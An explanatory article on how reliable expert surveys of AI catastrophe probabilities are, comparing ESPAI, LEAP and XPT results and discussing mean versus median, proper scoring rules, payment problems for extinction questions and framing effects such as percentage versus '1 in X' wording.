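# How reliable are expert surveys on the probability of an AI catastrophe?

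## What the surveys ask and what they have found

Expert surveys on AI catastrophe ask AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists to estimate the probability that AI will kill a large part of humanity, kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future away from people. The best-known series began in 2016. Median answers in the main surveys range from 0.38% to 10%, depending on whom the organizers asked and what they counted as a catastrophe. People informally call their own estimate their p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

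Such estimates made world news in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The news agency AFP reported the estimate in stories such as The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards.

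At about the same time, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and thought that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also reported that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future chief executive Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed more estimates, with 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Amodei, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

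These statements describe different outcomes, so they don't show agreement on a probability a little above 10%. Hubinger meant every human being dead within ten years, Amodei meant a "catastrophic outcome", and Christiano gave no figure and spoke of losing control, which need not kill anyone. Scribner notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Details also get lost in retelling. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later paraphrased it as "by 2030", which cuts the horizon from ten years to about four.

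### What kind of number this is

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes that something will happen. An airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash, by contrast, is calculated from a century of records of flights and crashes. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. The traditional way to make a subjective probability concrete is to treat it as a bet. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

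Elicitation means getting people to state their beliefs as numbers by a set procedure. The procedure includes the wording of the question, the questions before it, the boxes or sliders for the answer, and any payment from the organizers. Any of these can affect the answer, so a survey result reflects both the belief and the procedure.

Most forecasting procedures can be tested by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. A question about AI and extinction by 2100 has only one outcome, 74 years from now. A question with no end date is even harder to test because it can only resolve as "yes": as long as people are alive, the catastrophe could still happen. Even survival to 2100 would reveal little about which forecasts were better. If one forecaster gave extinction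 a 10% chance and another gave it 0.1%, they gave survival chances of 90% and 99.9%. Survival would therefore favor the second forecast by a ratio of only about 1.11, although the two extinction forecasts differ a hundredfold.

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". A survey collects a few thousand people's hunches under known conditions, rather than relying on one person's.

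### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most figures for what AI researchers as a group believe come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the one with a full published analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in October 2025. Around that time, Grace was still promising the 2024 results "soon" in *FAQ*, a set of answers to criticisms of the method.

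For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of everyone it could identify who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR), about 21,800 people. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 2,778 people answered, 15% of those with a working address. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and each participant could take $50 or direct an equivalent sum to charity. The team had first tested the payment on a small group, which responded at a substantially higher rate than a group offered nothing, so it extended the offer to everyone. The payment did not depend on the answers, so ESPAI is unincentivized in the sense that participants earned no more for careful answers than for careless ones.

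Most questions went to a random fraction of respondents to keep the questionnaire short. Two kinds of question were about extinction, and nearly every respondent answered one of each kind.

All respondents received the question about overall impact. They were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

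Later in the survey each respondent saw one of three direct questions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- Version 1 asked for the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome. About half the respondents received it, and their median was 5%.
- Version 2 asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it. The median was 10%, although the event is narrower than in version 1.
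- Version 3 repeated version 1 and added "within the next 100 years". The median was 5%.

Because respondents were assigned versions at random, the three groups should hold similar opinions on average, and Grace uses this to combine their answers. If one group puts the risk at 5% within a century, the whole population presumably puts it at 5% or more for all time. Grace concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of "extinction or similar". Every such question in the series since 2016 has produced a median of 5% or 10%.

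The organizers deliberately included "or similar" to cover outcomes in which people survive but have no say over anything, which they treat as comparable to extinction. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Grace suspects the share is low, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes when given space to comment, and AI researchers in general seem to worry more about things other than extinction. A newspaper that reports the ESPAI median as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" misstates what respondents were asked.

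About 68% of the same respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Reports of ESPAI sometimes give a much higher figure than 5% for the same question because they cite the mean instead of the median. Both figures are correct, since the median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked and the mean is their average. On version 1 the median was 5% and the mean about 16%.

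In an invented example with the same skew, ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.4% because the two highest answers contribute 120 of the 164 total points. If the highest answer were 30% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 11.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

On the survey's question about AI's overall impact, the mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% both times. A report could therefore accurately say that researchers had become less worried, based on the mean, or that their view had not changed, based on the median.

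The median can also shift sharply when a few answers change, because people like round numbers and their answers cluster at 5% and 10%, with few in between. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% on version 1 and 51% on version 2, which was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. If 3 or 4 in every 100 respondents to version 1 had answered 10% instead of 5%, the headline figure for AI researchers would now be 10%.

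Whether the mean or the median is the better summary depends on its use. Someone who doesn't know which respondents are right, and so weights them equally, ends up with the mean. It is the more natural figure for a decision about insuring against a disaster, because it reflects how high the minority's estimates are. The median better describes a typical researcher and is less affected by typing errors and protest answers. Neither shows the spread. On the overall-impact question, 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, about 20% gave it between 5% and 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more, so "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" describes a fairly small group in the middle.

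### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent large set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve people's forecasts. Since 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters in repeated waves. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

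LEAP defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. The panel gave probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, the median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. FRI summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, from a tiny base.

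These probabilities are conditional on how fast AI progresses, so none of them is the panel's estimate of the overall risk. To get that, each forecaster would have to judge how likely each scenario is. Suppose a forecaster's answers for 2100 match the medians, 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and the forecaster thinks no other scenario is possible. If the two scenarios seem equally likely, this person's overall probability is 6%. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, it is 3.6%. A report that "experts say 10%" is therefore wrong unless it states the condition, and much of the disagreement about the overall risk may be disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

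The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. FRI calculated how much of each expert's total risk estimate came from AI. The median share was about two thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

Answers to another question in the same wave show how much the estimates depend on the threshold. FRI asked how likely it is that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. When the threshold was hundreds of millions of deaths by the same date, experts on the same panel gave between 1% and 5%.

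Scribner reproduced a chart from a survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. These estimates are much higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, probably because "catastrophic harm" almost certainly means something far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

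### The main surveys side by side

In 2019 a separate team put ESPAI's overall-impact question to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table's figures for both projects come from Grace and colleagues.

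| Survey | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Median | Did pay depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey | 524 AI authors | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | None | 2% | No date at which to score |
| ESPAI 2023, overall impact | 2,704 AI authors | Same | None | 5% | No, flat $50 |
| ESPAI 2023, version 1 | 1,321 AI authors | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% | No, flat $50 |
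| ESPAI 2023, version 2 | 661 AI authors | Same outcome, from human inability to control AI | None | 10% | No, flat $50 |
| ESPAI 2023, version 3 | 655 AI authors | As version 1 | 100 years | 5% | No, flat $50 |
| XPT 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Not possible before 2100 |
| XPT 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | Not possible before 2100 |
| LEAP wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | Not possible before 2100 |
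| LEAP wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | Same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | Not possible before 2100 |

Hardly any two rows are directly comparable. ESPAI counts a permanent loss of human power in which nobody dies, and LEAP does not. LEAP counts a plague that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild, which falls outside ESPAI's direct questions. The XPT's extinction event is the strictest in the table and the hardest to bring about, which must be part of the reason its figures are low. The first two rows are the most comparable because they share a question and draw on overlapping conferences. The median rose from 2% to 5% between them, but ESPAI had also found 5% on the same question in 2016, so a steady rise in worry does not explain the increase.

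Some recent surveys ask about attitudes rather than probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. These results are easier to interpret as political views than to use as forecasts, because a person can want a slowdown whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

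### Three meanings of "reliable"

Whether these figures are reliable depends on what "reliable" means. An answer is *stable* if it stays the same when the question's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. It is *faithful* if it matches what the respondent privately believes. It is *accurate* if it is close to the real chance of the event, which in practice means that people who forecast this way do well over many questions.

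A survey answer can be stable, sincere or accurate without being all three. A campaigner who privately believes the probability is 3% but writes 20% on every questionnaire gives a stable answer that misreports their belief. Someone who has never thought about the question may sincerely write 1% on Monday and 10% on Thursday because they have no settled belief to report. And a profession can agree in good faith for decades on a number that is wrong.

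Critics and defenders of the surveys often argue about different questions, namely whether the forecasts are accurate and whether the surveys show what researchers believe. Shendruk attacks accuracy, citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are rough, and the 2023 paper notes that when respondents' answers differ so much, only a few can be near the truth. Grace's main defense is that the survey shows what researchers believe. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and thousands of answers from working researchers refute that, whether or not the answers are good forecasts. This defense requires only that the survey record researchers' beliefs roughly faithfully.

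Grace's other defense is more demanding, because it holds only if researchers' collective guesses are somewhat accurate. Governments that speed up or regulate a technology are already relying on a guess about the future, and Grace argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. Organizers can test stability directly by giving random groups different wordings. The usual forecasting tool for the other two properties is payment that depends on what happens, but ESPAI offered the same $50 for any answer.

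## Why payment for accuracy does not reach these questions

Replacing ESPAI's flat $50 payment with a bonus for accuracy would not have solved this problem. Meteorologists developed the formulas behind such bonuses in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). The bonuses work for questions that resolve within months, but they fail for a question about extinction by 2100 because the payment would come decades late, nobody would be alive to collect it if extinction happened, and a single outcome would be almost no evidence of who forecast well.

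### How to pay for an honest probability

The obvious way to pay forecasters, in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened, encourages them to exaggerate. For example, a forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain gets $30 if it rains and $70 if it doesn't. If they believe 30%, they can expect $58 on average for saying so, but $70 for saying 0%. Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that under this scheme everyone with a belief below 50% does best to say 0%, and everyone above 50% does best to say 100%.

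A proper scoring rule pays forecasters the most, on average, when they report their true beliefs. The best-known is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which pays a stake minus the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Let p be the probability the forecaster privately believes, r the probability they report, and the stake 1.

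- If the event happens, the pay is 1 − (1 − r)².
- If it doesn't, the pay is 1 − r².

The forecaster thinks the event has probability p, so the expected pay is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²]

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The forecaster controls only r, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when r equals p and otherwise lowers the expected pay by (r − p)², the squared gap between what the forecaster reports and what they believe. The honest report therefore has the highest expected pay. Some versions of the rule count the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the loss but leaves the best answer the same.

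Under the quadratic rule with $100 at stake, someone who privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% but writes 5%, fifty times as high, lowers their expected payment by about 24 cents ($100 times the square of the 0.049 gap). If no catastrophe happens, they receive $99.75 instead of almost exactly $100. If one does happen, they receive $9.75 instead of 20 cents, but they think that has only one chance in a thousand. Someone who believes 5% and writes 0.1% also loses 24 cents on average, while someone who believes 10% and writes 60% loses $25. The rule therefore penalizes large misstatements but barely penalizes misstatements within the range where most answers about AI catastrophe lie.

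The derivation assumes that people care only about their average pay. A cautious person might move their reported probability towards 50% to even out the two possible payments. Organizers can remove this motive by letting the score set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize.

### The logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The expected cost of reporting r while believing p is

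p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

For the person who believes 0.1% and writes 5%, this comes to about 0.046 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To compare that with the 24 cents under the quadratic rule, we can put both on a scale where an answer of 50% earns 0 points and a certain, correct answer earns 100, as the forecasting site Metaculus does for its logarithmic "Baseline" score. On this scale, the misreport lowers the expected score by about 1 point under the quadratic rule and 6.7 points under the logarithmic one.

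The logarithmic rule is also much better at separating tiny probabilities. A person who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.01% loses about 5 points on average under the logarithmic rule, against 0.04 under the quadratic rule. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic rules for such questions partly for this reason. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can recover under the quadratic rule, but the logarithmic rule gives them an infinitely bad score that no later forecast can offset.

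That unlimited penalty is hard to use in practice because no organizer can collect an infinite debt. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which keeps the worst Baseline score at −897 and the best at +99.9. The limit also excludes very small probabilities, such as the 0.08% chance that LEAP's median expert gave to catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow.

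### Payment that comes decades late

If a survey in 2026 promised to pay for accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100, the 24 cents would be due in 74 years. Someone who discounts future money by 3% a year would value that at less than 3 cents today, and someone who discounts it by 5% would value it at less than 1 cent. The respondent would also have to expect to be alive and trust that the organizer would still exist.

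Scoring can fail to encourage accuracy even when the answer is only five years away. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) quote a top 1% forecaster on CSET-Foretell who was estimating the chance that the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. A "yes" would bring a lot of points, but a "no" would probably take five years to arrive, and the forecaster expected not to care about the score by then. This gives forecasters a reason to report too high a probability.

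Delay also weakens the fear of being wrong in public. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite Tetlock's earlier finding that accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", experts attached to one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock thought that late feedback had emboldened them to follow the theory. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from the XPT, where the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This could mean that people are less careful once nobody can check them, or that these forecasters sincerely believe the danger lies decades away.

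### Nobody collects after extinction

A scoring rule has to pay in both outcomes to work. If humanity is extinct, the forecaster gets nothing whatever they reported, so the half of the formula that rewards a high report disappears. What remains of the expected pay under the quadratic rule is

(1 − p) × (1 − r²)

Forecasters can be paid for their accuracy about extinction only if humanity survives. Under a quadratic scoring rule with a $100 stake, someone who believes the probability of extinction is p and reports r therefore expects to receive $100 × (1 − p)(1 − r²). For any p below 100%, this amount falls as r rises, so reporting 0% pays best whether the person thinks extinction has a 0.1% chance or a 90% chance. Someone who believes 50% and reports it gives up $12.50 in expected payment. The logarithmic rule has the same flaw, because its infinite penalty for reporting 0% applies only if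 extinction happens, when nobody is left to pay it.

Catastrophes with survivors are less clear-cut. Suppose someone expects money received after a catastrophe to be worth a fraction s of what it is worth otherwise. The best report is then

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

The reported probability is p when s is 1 and zero when s is 0. Someone who believes the probability is 5% and expects money to keep a tenth of its value would report about 0.5%. The incentive to give a low answer is therefore strongest for literal extinction and weaker for LEAP's event, which most people might survive.

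Forecasters have noticed the problem. The Metaculus question *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) stays open until January 2, 2100. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader quoted a half-joking Metaculus comment that recommended giving extinction the lowest possible probability. Another reader replied with rough estimates of a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is still alive, and a 15% chance that such a user would still care. Together these give the user about a one-in-10,000 chance of enjoying the reward, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it. The argument is convincing for 2100, but the same reader conceded that the temptation may be real on questions that resolve sooner.

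Extinction would leave nobody to pay, so an organizer could try paying part of the money in advance. Everyone would immediately receive the amount due if extinction happens, and survivors would later receive a top-up to the amount due if it doesn't. With $100 at stake, a report of 5% would bring $9.75 now and $90 in 2100, and a report of 0.1% would bring 20 cents now and $99.80 in 2100. This restores the incentive to be honest, but only if people value a dollar in 2100 as much as a dollar today. If they value it at a fraction v of today's dollar, someone who believes the probability is p does best to report 1 − v(1 − p). Someone who believes 0.1% and takes 10% off the later payment would report about 10%. Interest on the top-up could offset ordinary discounting, but the organizer would have to know how much each respondent doubted the payment.

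The XPT mostly did not pay participants for their extinction forecasts. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about other participants' answers. For extinction, the organizers largely relied on people with good track records to say what they thought.

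### What one outcome reveals

Even if forecasters fully trusted that they would be paid, organizers could not tell good forecasters from bad ones, because survival to 2100 fits a low forecast only slightly better than a high one. If humanity survives, the quadratic rule would pay the XPT's median superforecaster about 9 cents more than its median AI expert on a $100 stake. Favoring the superforecaster's number by 20 to 1, still a modest margin, would take about 110 independent questions of this kind, all resolving "no".

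Shorter-term questions about rare events are of limited help. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and is correct, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen. If the true chance of each is 1%, there is still about a 37% chance that none will happen. So even if none of the 100 disasters happens, the forecaster's estimates could be ten times too low. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose having forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where they can get feedback without waiting for real events. It is an open question whether this practice would improve forecasts of real disasters.

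### Contests that pay only the winner

Many forecasting tournaments rank people by score and reward only the best, with money or status. This distorts reports even when the scoring rule is proper. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely.

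Some contestants do make such calculations. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, on the data science site Kaggle, modeled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. In simulations of a five-question tournament, Sempere and Lawsen found that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two questions.

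Contrary to a common reply, asking enough questions does not generally make honesty the winning strategy, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. A forecaster who is far ahead can protect the lead by moving towards the others' answers. In one of their cases, a forecaster who knows that each event has a 90% chance does better to report 70% when everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's answers. Those conditions may hold in many real tournaments, but a single extinction question is about the worst case. The prize can be awarded only if humanity survives, and then the lowest report wins, so every contestant has a reason to report a lower probability than the others.

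These distortions could affect who earns the title of superforecaster, which originally went to the top 2% of a tournament. Sempere and Lawsen also found a fault in the score used by the public platform Good Judgment Open. When a question resolved early, the score covered only the days until then, which gave early forecasts extra weight. If an event had a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise resolved "no" after a year, the initial forecast with the best expected score was 74%. Many disaster questions have this structure, because only the disaster can resolve them early. Sempere and Lawsen thought the original superforecasters' lead was too large for such faults to explain, so the distortions justify caution about the title but not dismissing it.

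### What shapes an unscored answer

Without a working payment for accuracy, a respondent still has reasons to give one answer rather than another. A simple model has three terms: the effort of thinking, the comfort or usefulness of a particular answer, and accuracy. Write C for the cost of effort, b for what the respondent gains from each unit by which the answer is higher (negative if a low answer is more comfortable), and a for the stake on accuracy. The value of reporting r is then

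−C + b × r − a × (r − p)²

and the best report is p + b/(2a), within the limits of 0% and 100%. Suppose that an answer ten percentage points higher is worth $1 to someone, perhaps because it supports a cause. With $100 at stake on accuracy, that person would overstate their belief by five points. With $10,000 at stake, the overstatement would be a twentieth of a point.

When a is zero, the belief p drops out of the formula. A respondent who followed it would think as little as possible and pick whichever end of the scale is more comfortable, or any number if b is also zero. Most ESPAI respondents didn't do this, since their answers spread across the scale. Something other than money must keep answers near beliefs, perhaps honesty, curiosity or the habit of answering questions properly. These act like a private stake on accuracy that organizers can't see or set. If that stake is worth $10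 to a person instead of $100, the same $1 motive shifts the answer by 50 points instead of five.

Even when payment for accuracy works, it is hard to pay people enough to think carefully. Neyman shows that the expected gain from learning something that changes one's belief equals the expected loss from misreporting that belief by the same amount. With a $100 stake, thinking hard enough to move from a first guess of 5% to a considered 0.1% is therefore worth 24 cents, and making it worth $24 would take a $10,000 stake. Copying other people's forecasts often takes less effort than thinking, and Sempere and Lawsen judged that a new Metaculus user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community's median forecast on every question.

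Researchers may have political reasons to shift the survey average, upward if they want regulation or downward if they fear a backlash against the field. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) covers the general case of an expert who cares about the decision the forecast will inform. Some scholars want scoring rules to penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because missing a real danger is worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this because a deliberately skewed forecast would damage the credibility of the exercise. They would collect unbiased forecasts first and let policymakers weigh the two kinds of error afterwards.

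A forecast can also change the probability of the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes it does not. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, in two simple models of this effect, no strictly proper rule makes truthful reporting optimal unless the event's probability is exactly 50%. The effect is negligible for one anonymous respondent among thousands, but it could matter for a well-known researcher whose warning leads a laboratory or a government to act.

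Experiments can separate these influences. If people answer with little effort, their estimates should change when organizers give them more time, pay them for care on nearer questions, or change the wording without changing the meaning. If comfort or usefulness affects answers, they should differ between public and anonymous settings and resemble the answers of the respondent's group, and a penalty for being wrong should shrink those differences. To test the effect of rewarding accuracy, organizers can compare people's scored short-run forecasts with their unscored long-run ones, or pay them now for predicting what other forecasters will say. Changing the wording is the easiest of these tests because it requires no payment or waiting.

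## How wording changes the number

Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording or response format of a question changes people's answers about the same event. Reported framing effects in surveys about AI range from none to a factor of 750,000. The largest comes from a sample of the public. Effects found among AI researchers are mostly a factor of two to four.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

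Alongside the XPT, FRI put the tournament's extinction questions to several hundred college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take surveys. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. These figures lie between those of the superforecasters and those of the experts. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), that FRI later showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities. One of these, according to Grace, was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. FRI then asked for the extinction probabilities again, this time in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

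The first answer, a 5% risk of extinction, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. The ratio between the two answers about AI is 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530.

The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because FRI changed the response scale and added the examples at the same time. For extinction from any cause, the combinations look like this:

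| | No rare events as examples | Rare events as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | 5% | Not asked |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The order could matter too. People who get the same question again after a short lesson on rare events may conclude that their first answer was wrong. Measuring this would require a group that simply answered the percentage question twice, and Karger mentioned none.

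In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), readers disagreed about why people gave different estimates in percentages than in odds. One thought each format led people to expect a certain range of answers, because they mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of extinction risk, but the equivalent "1 in a thousand" felt high. Another suspected that the examples shown with the question caused the difference, and outlined a replication to test the two explanations separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing very rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing only more common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die and a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car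 accident.

FRI tested one variation on the public. It removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to convey that they thought the risk was very low. In either case, they didn't have "1 in 15 million" in mind before FRI showed them the list.

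The 1-in-15-million estimate is also odd. If that were the chance of extinction from all causes in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and the rate stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. So the low answer is no better a guide to the public's real estimate than the high one, and it may well be further from the truth.

Percentage answers can also mislead, because some people probably choose a figure for how it looks. Karger paraphrased an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and extinction. Asked whether she meant zero, Khan said no, maybe 15%. On a scale from 0 to 100, 15 looks like a low number.

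Reference events can make estimates more accurate when the right answer is known. In a single podcast exchange, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then heard the figure for lightning and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. At the time, Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on questions with known answers, and its first few hundred participants were more accurate under some formats than others. Nobody knows whether a format that works for bee stings also works for an event that has no base rate.

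According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers may think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. The paper recommends expected frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as 5 in every 100 people, over percentages with decimals for risks below 1%. Even doctors have struggled with such frequencies. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), doctors found it close to impossible to imagine one hundred patients with a certain kind of esophageal cancer, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. They were also uneasy about marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1, and when they had to put several estimates on the same line, they seemed to space their marks to look nice.

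As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about AI researchers' quantitative training. That's plausible, but a smaller effect could still be very large. One reader replied that the employee would still be right if superforecasters' estimates dropped by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four.

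### Three versions of the extinction question

The three direct questions in ESPAI are a cleaner experiment because each respondent was randomly assigned one of them and all three used percentages. Version 1 asked about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Version 2 asked only about cases caused by a human failure to control AI, yet the median answer was 10%.

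Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so anyone who gives the narrower event a 10% chance must give the broader one at least 10%. No respondent contradicted this, because each answered only one version. But respondents were assigned to versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. If everyone who answered version 2 would have given version 1 at least as high a probability, then the median and every other percentile should be at least as high for version 1, apart from chance.

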